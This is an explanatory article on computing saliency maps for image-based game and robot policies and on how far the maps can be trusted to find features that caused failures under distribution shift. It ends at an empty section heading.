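# Saliency maps for visual policies: finding changed features, and how far the maps can be trusted

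## Visual policies and the two kinds of change a saliency map is asked to find

A visual policy is a trained network that takes images, sometimes with other inputs such as a written instruction, and outputs actions. Visual policies play video games, steer simulated bodies and move robot arms. A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an input image a score meant to show how much it influenced a chosen output of the network. Researchers compute these maps because nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights why a robot arm moved left rather than right.

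A new tablecloth can make a robot arm fail more often at tasks it has learned. *Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real arm with three policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf. The team then swapped the tablecloth for ones with unfamiliar patterns and ran 20 trials per task. The success rate of π0 fell from 38.8% to 13.8%. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. GE-ACT, which builds on a model that predicts future video frames, fell from 23.8% to 3.8%. The team's own policy, which learns to predict the outlines of the arm and the objects instead of raw pixels, kept the largest share of its successes but still fell from 67.5% to 27.5%. Changes in lighting and object colour did less damage to all three policies.

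Some vocabulary is necessary before asking what went wrong. A policy, in the strict sense that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning the network acts, receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it so as to raise the return. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

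$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards count for less. Imitation learning trains the network without a reward, to reproduce the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations, as in the tablecloth trials. For these policies, the success rate replaces the return as the measure of performance.

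A game-playing network typically produces action scores, one number per available action, which a final step turns into probabilities. Robot policies often output a movement directly, and the movement then takes the place of the scores. Many reinforcement-learning agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of the return from the present situation. A saliency map always describes one chosen output, and the choice matters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game agent whose value estimate peaked just before the wall at the end of a level. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it every time it got there, so a map of that value estimate would be a poor guide to the agent's movements.

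The new tablecloth is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in later. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) use the term for changes in what the user wants as well as changes in the scene. Most work on saliency concerns changes in the scene.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A network with weights $\theta$ maps an image $x$ to an output $f_\theta(x)$. One use of saliency maps is to compare scenes, with the weights held fixed, and look for the changed feature that caused a failure. A changed feature is anything in the scene, such as a background or an object's position, that differs between training and deployment.

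In an example from Peng and colleagues, a robot that saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory crashes into the coffee table when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner has no good way to tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's location is to blame. Their method searches for the smallest edit to the scene that brings the policy's actions close to those in a human demonstration, then shows the owner the repaired run beside the failed one. A saliency map could give a quicker answer, since it needs neither a demonstration nor an image editor. The owner looks at where the map is bright in the failed run.

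The other question is whether the policy's reliance on features has changed. It holds the image fixed and compares the weights $\theta$ before some further training with the weights $\theta'$ after it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) saved copies of game-playing agents at intervals during training and watched their saliency maps change. In Breakout, the policy's map settled on the ball and paddle. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison between two agents. The maps of an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity narrowed onto platform edges and collectible items, while those of a standard agent stayed diffuse throughout.

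*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) measures such a shift. It ran saved agents on one standard set of images and compared their saliency maps with maps of human attention. The correlation rose during training, to 0.320. But maps from untrained networks also correlated positively with the human ones, so some of the resemblance does not come from what the agents learned.

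Answering one question does not answer the other. If an engineer retrains the toy-picking arm on a dozen tablecloths and the new map gives the cloth a lower score, that is some evidence that the arm's reliance on the cloth has changed. It does not establish that the cloth caused the original failure, because someone might have bumped the camera while setting the table.

### What it takes to blame a changed feature

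The claim that the tablecloth broke the policy contains three separate findings:

1. The tablecloth differs between training and deployment.
2. The policy's output depends on the tablecloth, across the range from the old cloth to the new one.
3. That dependence lowered the return.

A real visual change can be harmless. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a robot that picks up objects on request. When they covered the wall behind the workspace with patterned paper, its success rate fell from 91.7% to 88.9%, a drop of about one run in 36. Covering the tabletop with the same patterned paper reduced it to 52.8%, though a person would notice both changes equally easily. In a similar comparison in *Predictive Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), a person standing unusually close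 to the table left a robot's success rate roughly unchanged. A steady success rate shows only that any change in the policy's output did no harm, not that the output stayed the same.

A policy's output can depend on a feature that has not changed and does no harm. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, though the left-hand route is just as short. The sign fully determines the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. If someone repainted it to point left, the car would turn left and arrive no later, so even a changed feature that the output depends on can be harmless.

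The third finding concerns what a policy depends on, so it cannot stand entirely alone, but the feature involved need not have changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a task in which a robot pulls a target book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The training data contained both movements equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. In the test, the background stayed white, the colour associated with horizontal pulls, and only the number and position of the surrounding books varied. The policy failed, and the analysis traced the failures to its reliance on the white background, which a list of changed features would have omitted. One diagnostic method, which learned to tell failed states from successful ones, identified the stacked book instead. A second method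 identified the training demonstrations that drove the failures, which were horizontal pulls against white, and rebalancing the data accordingly raised the success rate to 84%.

The white background is a spurious feature: it goes with the right action in training but does not determine it. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the idea formally for a picking task. Let $u$ be the object's shape and pose, and $v$ a background texture that always accompanies that object in the training data. An ideal policy satisfies

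$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u),$$

so that once $u$ is known, the texture makes no difference to the probability of any action $a$. A policy that has learned the shortcut breaks this equation, and it tends to do so when $v$ is easier to learn than $u$. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting as typical cases. More data is not a cure in itself. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the point that extra data helps only when it introduces the relevant variation, so a thousand more demonstrations on the old tablecloth would leave the arm about where it was. Nor is it always obvious which features are spurious. In Peng and colleagues' example, an owner who regards the glass object as a cup and not a mug would want the robot to take the material into account.

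The return can also fall after a feature changes even though the policy does not depend on that feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the end. The agent learned to run to the end of each level, and it mostly ignored the coin when they moved it. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible. The coin fails the second finding, yet a person would point to the moved coin, and the policy needed to depend on it more.

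Even the first finding takes some care, because scenes rarely change in only one respect. Xie and colleagues note that a robot's failure on an unfamiliar kitchen counter could come from the counter's appearance or from its height. In Majumdar and colleagues' trials, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%. A thickly padded tablecloth changes both the height of the toy and the colours around it. An intervention can separate such causes by deliberately changing one part of the scene or image, with the rest held fixed, to measure the effect. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, borrow the term "fat-hand" from causal modelling for an intervention that aims at one thing and unintentionally alters another. Adding the padded cloth would be a fat-hand intervention, whereas adding a thin cloth with a new pattern, on the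 same table under the same light, comes much closer to changing appearance alone.

### Where a saliency map can help

A saliency map can help with the second finding at most. It relates regions of an image to an output of the network. It does not compare the image with the training data, so it cannot show whether a bright tablecloth is new. It also does not show how the output affects the return, which depends on everything that happens afterwards.

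Beechey and colleagues formalise the gap between output and return by separating an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. They attribute each to features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides credit among contributors. Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), shows that applying the rule to a policy explains the agent's decisions but not its performance. Applying it to the value estimate explains only how the estimate arises. The result covers only Shapley values, but the reason for it also applies to saliency maps in general. A method that uses only the network's output cannot measure what the action then does in the world.

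Atrey and colleagues found the same gap in an experiment where they altered the score displayed in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in several ways. The alterations lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same.

Many saliency maps measure the effect of very small changes to the image, or of blurring a patch, and neither matches the change of cloth on the kitchen table. For example, a hypothetical policy's score for closing the gripper might stay flat while the cloth's brightness is between 0 and 0.5, then climb steeply above that. For the old cloth, at 0.3, a map built from tiny changes gives brightness a score of zero, yet switching to the new cloth, at 0.9, shifts the output a great deal. The map is correct for small changes to the old image but misleading about a change this large.

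Faithfulness is the degree to which a map's scores match the real effect of the regions on the network's output. It depends on the kind of change, so a map can be faithful for small disturbances but not for a change of cloth. Even with a perfectly faithful map, the first and third findings would require other evidence.

Researchers disagree about how useful saliency maps are. Greydanus and colleagues hold that the maps reveal enough about what a policy relies on to expose agents that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons. Atrey and colleagues argue that a map only suggests hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the game itself. Others use saliency as a training signal. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, masks the non-salient regions of the image so that a robot model is less likely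 to learn shortcuts from them. This use could be justified even if the maps explain very little, because it is judged by how often the robot succeeds in scenes that were not in its training data.

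## How saliency maps for policies are computed

### Choosing the output

In a game-playing network, the usual output to explain is the score of the action the agent took. In some networks these scores are logits, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the sum runs over all available actions. Other networks produce Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy.

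Researchers tend to prefer logits to probabilities, because a region can raise an action's probability just by lowering the scores of other actions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using the raw scores of an image classifier, and Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps for their Atari agents. A map of a single logit can also mislead. If a tablecloth adds 1 to every logit, the map will mark the tablecloth even though the probabilities stay the same. An engineer who wants to know why an arm moved left rather than right can map the difference between the logits for those two actions.

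The actor is the part of an agent that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that estimates value. Their maps can differ on the same frame. In Breakout, the actor's map marked the ball and paddle, while the critic's map marked a corner of the brick wall. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) used a similar difference to find programming errors. Their network computed Q-values from two internal streams, one for the value of the situation and one for the relative advantage of each action. An early version scored over 3,000 points despite the errors, about as well as a comparable agent. Separate maps of the two streams showed that only the advantage stream was learning, and the team traced two errors to the value stream.

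A robot policy's movement is a list of numbers: three for the gripper's position, say, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each number has its own map. A method that alters the image can also score the whole movement at once, by how far it shifts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a(x) - a(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $a(x)$ is the movement for the original image and $a(\tilde{x})$ the movement for the altered one. The components need scaling first, so that centimetres and degrees count comparably. A gradient method cannot use this distance. The distance has its minimum, zero, at the original image, so its slope there is zero for every pixel. Gradient methods therefore need a particular component, or one pass through the network for each.

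Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short run of future movements computed together from one image. A chunk of 16 movements with seven numbers each has 112 outputs. The map for the first movement may mark the gripper, while the map for the last may mark the shelf. Anyone who makes a single map of the policy therefore has to choose some of the outputs or average over them, and ought to state which they did.

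### Gradient-based maps

The plain gradient map rests on a linear approximation. Near the image $x_0$, the output behaves roughly like

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

so each entry of $w$ gives the change in the output per unit of change in one pixel's value. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training, also computes these derivatives with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest across the three colour channels, which leaves one score per pixel. The cost is one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has.

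These maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image a step too small for a person to notice and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives changed a great deal. Their remedy averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

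$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on their images. The maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes. They judged the results by eye, and they concede that the smoothing might have some other cause.

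Guided backpropagation gets a cleaner picture by changing the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Let $X$ be the number that entered such a unit on the forward pass, and $R$ the derivative arriving from above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation sends down $R$ if $X > 0$ and zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires $R > 0$:

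$$R_{\text{down}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[X > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

Guided backpropagation aims to keep only the evidence that pushes the output up. It still takes one backward pass, but the result is no longer the derivative of any particular function. Rosynski and colleagues compared several methods on agents for Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. They found plain gradients too noisy for debugging and guided backpropagation the most stable, meaning that its highlights persisted on most frames of a video. This criterion concerns how the maps look, so a map could meet it without being faithful.

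Grad-CAM works at a convolutional layer inside the network. Such a layer holds many feature maps, each a grid of responses from one learned detector. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of detector $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM first gives each detector a weight, its average derivative over the $Z$ positions in the grid, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

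The last step enlarges $L$ to the size of the image. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a backward pass as far as the chosen layer. Because each detector has a single weight for the whole grid, a coin detector that fires on two coins will highlight both, even if only the nearer one affects the action. Rosynski and colleagues got their best maps from the first convolutional layer, and maps from later layers located features less precisely. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM never marked the oxygen gauge or the divers already collected, and it sometimes produced inverted maps, which were dark where the features were.

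All the methods so far use slopes at or close to the actual image. A slope can be zero where a feature matters a great deal, because the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by collecting slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual image $x$:

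$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then have a property called completeness. They add up exactly to the difference in output between the two images:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

A sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference, and using more points if they don't.

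A policy may have no neutral image to use as the baseline. Black is a natural way to represent "nothing there" for an image classifier, which tends to give a black image a score near zero, but a steering network shown a black image still outputs a steering command. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there, so a black mug on a white table cannot show up in the map.

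Sundararajan and colleagues support integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties a good attribution ought to have. One of them, linearity, requires the map of a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps. Of all the paths from baseline to image, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

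FullGrad gives credit to parts of the network as well as to pixels. Each unit adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted inputs. For a network built from ReLU units, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

where $b_j$ runs over all the biases. The second sum can be large. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that an image classifier using only the bias term still got more than 30% of CIFAR-100, a 100-class test, right. In a convolutional layer each bias acts at every position, so its share of the output forms a picture that one can lay over the image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each of these pictures to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it and adds them all together with the pixel term.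 One backward pass supplies every derivative it needs. But the rescaling breaks the exact sum, and the biases of the final, fully connected layers drop out because they have no position.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show why some such loss is unavoidable. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region it is exactly linear. Ideally, a map would depend only on the linear function that holds around the image and would also account for the whole output. A map cannot always do both, because a linear function of $D$ pixels has $D$ slopes and a constant, while a map has only $D$ numbers. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole output, but its scores depend on more than the local linear function. For example, suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores for $x_1$ and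 $x_2$ are 10 and 6 at $(4,4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$. The ranking of the two inputs is reversed, even though the same linear function holds at both points.

### Perturbation maps

Perturbation methods run the network on altered images and record how its output changes. They need no derivatives, so they also work on agents whose internals are inaccessible.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one patch at a time. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a soft mask that is near 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame blends the two:

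$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score of the patch is half the squared change in the logits, summed over all actions:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2$$

Replacing the logits with the value estimate gives the critic's map. Scoring every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame in each direction takes 256 forward passes, so a video of a 2,000-frame episode takes about half a million.

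The blur makes a small object's position uncertain without adding a new shape to the scene, as a grey square would. But blurring the middle of a plain tablecloth doesn't change how it looks, so the cloth will score near zero there even if its colour controls the policy. These agents also had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that has already inferred the ball's path from earlier frames may lose little when the ball is blurred, so the ball can score low even if it is important.

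Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead. Their program finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen, paints over the object in the background colour, and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. A positive $w$ marks an object that raises the expected return and a negative one marks a threat, so the map keeps a sign that the squared score loses. They put the cost at $2k$ forward passes for $k$ objects. Storing the result for the original screen would bring it down to $k+1$. This suits Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts and pellets always look alike and the background has one colour. In a kitchen, something else would have to find the objects, and there is no obvious colour to paint over a tablecloth with.

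*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both scores mark features irrelevant to the chosen action. In one chess position, Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every move, so both methods mark it as important, although it has no part in the trap. The blur method also marks a black pawn, because its score measures the change across all actions and removing the pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive.

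Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. The first measures whether removing a feature hurts the chosen action $\hat{a}$ in particular. It turns the Q-values into relative scores with a softmax and takes the drop:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a}), \qquad P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

where $s'$ is the altered state. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. The second quantity measures whether the removal reshuffles the other actions among themselves. It applies a softmax to all the actions except $\hat{a}$, giving $P_{\text{rem}}$, and compares the results before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

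$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ is 1 when the other actions keep their proportions and approaches 0 as they change. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The cost is again one forward pass per feature. Suppose an agent has three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0, takes the first, and loses a feature. Treating the scores as both logits and Q-values, the three methods compare as follows:

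| Effect of removing the feature | Half squared change | Drop in Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen action's score falls by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| The last action's score rises by 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

The first change has no effect on the agent's behaviour, and only SARFA gives it a score of zero. Either of the other two would make the agent switch to another action, but the drop in Q-value misses one of them entirely. SARFA marks both, but gives a lower score to the one that works by promoting a rival action. This suits the question Puri and colleagues ask, "what supports this move?" It is less clearly an improvement for someone who wants to find whatever made a policy switch actions.

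Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps from the blur method's score and 25% with maps from the drop in Q-value. The accompanying text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, which is inconsistent with these figures. The result is good evidence that SARFA marks pieces a player should look at. It is weaker evidence that the maps reflect how Stockfish weighed those pieces, since a map can mark the right pieces without doing so. Puri and colleagues list other limits: removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square, some removals produce impossible positions, and scoring features one at a time ignores how they combine.

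### Learned masks and attention weights

A second network can learn to draw the map. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, freeze a trained policy and train a mask generator $g$ on the states it meets, with two aims. The policy should act the same when it sees only the masked image, and the mask should keep as little as possible:

$$a\big(g(x) \odot x\big) \approx a(x), \qquad \text{with } \lVert g(x) \rVert_1 \text{ as small as possible}$$

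Because the first aim compares actions and needs no classes, the method suits continuous movements such as steering. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a generator called VisionMask to produce one mask for each available action. The generator is also trained so that the policy rates all actions equally when given only the discarded part of the image. Both methods need a training run for every policy they explain, after which each map takes a single pass. The filling for the discarded regions still matters, because Zuo and colleagues found that their agents were sensitive to black pixels and blurring. They used constant colours that differ from game to game.

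Some policies contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each patch of the image, with the weights adding up to 1, and pass on the weighted mixture of what the patches contain. People lay these weights over the image as a kind of saliency map and read a large weight as importance. This takes little extra computation, but it only works for a network that already has such layers. A VLA has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, so someone must pick one set or average them. A weight also measures how much of a patch enters one mixture inside the network, which differs from how much the output would change if the patch changed. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a network with a memory, information can also reach the output by routes that bypass attention.

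### Two features that do the same job

Let $f$ be the logit for "move right" in a simple game. Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is visible and 0 when it is not, let $w$ do the same for a wall, and suppose the policy has learned

$$f(c,w) = \min(1,\, c + w)$$

Either the coin or the wall alone brings the output to 1. On a frame with both, $(1,1)$, the sum is 2 and the output has levelled off at 1. The slope is zero for both objects, so the plain gradient map is blank. A perturbation map that masks one object at a time is also blank, because masking the coin gives $f(0,1) = 1$ and masking the wall gives $f(1,0) = 1$. The output falls to 0 only when both are masked.

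SmoothGrad would hardly help. With noise of 20%, the sum $c + w$ has a standard deviation of about 0.28, and it must fall by 1 before the gradient becomes nonzero. This happens in roughly one noisy copy out of 5,000. FullGrad's result depends on how the network computes the function. The network could compute it as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c - w)$, with two biases of 1. At $(1,1)$ the ReLU is off, so FullGrad attributes the whole output to the outer bias, which belongs to the final layer and has no position on the map.

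Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ does find both objects. Along the straight line, each slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the coin and the wall get 0.5 each, and the scores sum to the full change of 1. The even split depends on the path. A path that first raised the wall to 1 and then the coin would give the wall a score of 1 and the coin a score of 0.

Masking pairs of regions would also expose the redundancy, but the 256 patches of an Atari frame make 32,640 pairs to test. The behavior of learned masks depends on the aims they are trained on. Keeping only the coin, only the wall, or half of each meets both of Shi and colleagues' aims equally well, so the mask may well leave one of them out. Zuo and colleagues' extra requirement should prevent that, because a discarded wall would still push the agent to the right.

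A dark region on a map can mean that the policy ignores the feature there, or that it can get the same information from another feature. The second is more likely when a background and an object always appeared together in training.

### Comparing two images

To find the feature that broke a policy, an engineer will want to compare a failed frame with a training frame. The obvious step is to compute a map for each and subtract. Take maps that multiply each pixel's value $x_i$ by its slope $g_i$, and mark the training frame with a prime. The difference has two parts:

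$$x_i g_i - x'_i g'_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,g_i + x'_i\,(g_i - g'_i)$$

The first part reflects a change in the scene and the second a change in sensitivity, and subtraction mixes them. Suppose the coin is half hidden in both frames, so its value is 0.5, and the wall is present in the training frame but missing from the new one. The output falls from 1 to 0.5, and both slopes rise from 0 to 1. The coin's score rises from 0 to 0.5, while the wall's stays at 0 because its value is now 0. Subtraction therefore highlights the coin and not the wall, even though only the wall changed.

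Integrated gradients avoids this if the training frame is the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states completeness for a general baseline, so the baseline need not be a black image. With the training frame as the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives every unaltered pixel a score of exactly zero, and the remaining scores add up to the change in the output. In the half-hidden coin example, the coin scores 0 and the wall scores $-0.5$, which is the full drop in the output.

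When both objects start fully visible and only the wall disappears, the input goes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 1 along the whole path, so the wall gets 0. This is correct, because the change in the wall did not affect the output. If both objects disappear, going from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, each gets $-0.5$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) interprets each such score as a contribution to part of the change in output. The score does not predict the effect of bringing back one object, since putting back the coin alone would restore the output completely.

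The method needs aligned frames because it compares each pixel with the pixel in the same position. If the camera has been nudged or the arm is a few centimetres further along, almost everything counts as changed. An object that has moved shows up twice, where it was and where it is now. The best case is a fixed camera photographing the same arrangement with the old tablecloth and then the new one. Even then, the path between the two photographs runs through blends that look like double exposures. The policy's slopes may be odd there, since nothing in the training data resembles these blends. If the policy has a memory, the earlier frames must also be the same for both photographs.

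To compare two checkpoints of a policy on one image, one can subtract the old checkpoint's integrated gradients map from the new one's. Because integrated gradients is linear, the result is exactly the map of the difference between the two networks, provided that both maps use the same baseline. This also works for plain gradients, but not after taking absolute values or after rescaling each map to its own brightest pixel, which many programs do before display. If retraining halved a policy's sensitivity to everything in the scene, the two rescaled maps would look identical. Rosynski and colleagues saw a similar problem in their videos. Scaling each frame separately made the highlights flash, while a single scale for the whole video made the changes smoother and let weak responses look weak.

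## The view that saliency shows what a policy relies on

Two agents can earn the same rewards and play in much the same way while using different parts of the screen, and watching them play will not show which parts each one uses. Greydanus and colleagues use this difficulty to argue for saliency maps. They call an agent overfit if it scores well by exploiting accidental features of its training environment.

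To test whether maps can expose such agents, they built some on purpose. For each of three Atari games, they trained new agents to predict the actions of a strong "expert" agent. They added a row of hint pixels at the top of every frame, one of which lit up to mark the expert's most probable action. An agent could copy the expert by reading the hints, without following the game. Control agents saw hint pixels with random values, so they had to learn from the game itself.

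The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not tell the overfit agents from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps, made by blurring one patch at a time, differed clearly between the two groups in all three games, with the overfit agents' maps highlighting the hint pixels.

They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents, one overfit and one a control, had the more robust strategy. The students first watched plain videos, then the same videos with saliency maps.

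| Agent named as more robust | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

This is a net shift of seven of the 31 students. Every student saw the plain video first, so a second viewing could account for some of the shift. A second viewing is less likely to explain the answers to another question, which asked what the overfit agent mainly looked at. Without maps, 67.7% of the students named the ball, and with maps the same share named the hint pixels. Even with the maps, though, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent.

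### Why a planted cue is an easy test

The control agents strengthen this experiment because their frames contained the same row of dots. A method that simply marked bright dots would have marked them for both kinds of agent.

But hint pixels are about as easy to find as a spurious feature can be. They sit in a fixed place at the edge of the frame, so blurring one patch removes them without obscuring the game. They indicate which action to take, so an agent that uses them needs little else. The researchers also knew where to look before they made any maps.

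A tablecloth is harder for a saliency method to identify than hint pixels. It fills much of the image and lies directly behind the objects the robot needs to see. It is only loosely correlated with the right action, and blurring the middle of a plain one leaves the image unchanged. A method could therefore find hint pixels every time and still miss the cloth. The experiment also doesn't test for false alarms, because nobody knew in advance what else in the frame the agents were using.

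### Reading the maps of ordinary agents

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps on agents without planted cues. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the maps, almost nothing was bright except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent was exploiting Pong's determinism by repeating a precise series of moves that worked against this one opponent.

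The map alone does not establish this conclusion, because the ball can also score low when an agent remembers the ball's path from earlier frames. Testing the agent against a different opponent would help distinguish the two explanations.

The comparison of checkpoints that showed the Breakout policy's map settling on the ball and paddle also covered Space Invaders. The half-trained agents' maps centred on the shield in front of the ship, and these agents seemed to be firing upwards without aiming. Maps from later in training highlighted particular targets, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. However, all the maps used frames from games played by fully trained agents, and a half-trained agent might seldom reach those positions by itself.

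The maps also helped with debugging. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and their maps marked the corridors of the maze but neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man. Corridors change in appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, so the researchers inferred that the agents were using them to track his position. This led them to check the reward function, which had no penalty for being caught by a ghost. Anyone can confirm that by reading the function, but only the maps support the claim about corridors, and Atrey and colleagues object to this kind of inference.

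Rosynski and colleagues used saliency maps to repair an agent that failed to learn. The agent had bidirectional recurrent layers, and guided backpropagation from its output to the image gave nothing. When they mapped one layer at a time, they saw signs of learning in the first three layers and none from the bidirectional layers onwards. They replaced the bidirectional layers with LSTMs, a common kind of memory layer, and the agent began to learn immediately. This is good evidence that the maps had located the fault. But it concerns whether any information gets from the image to the output, a much coarser question than whether the policy relies on the ball or the paddle.

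### A spurious feature that nobody planted

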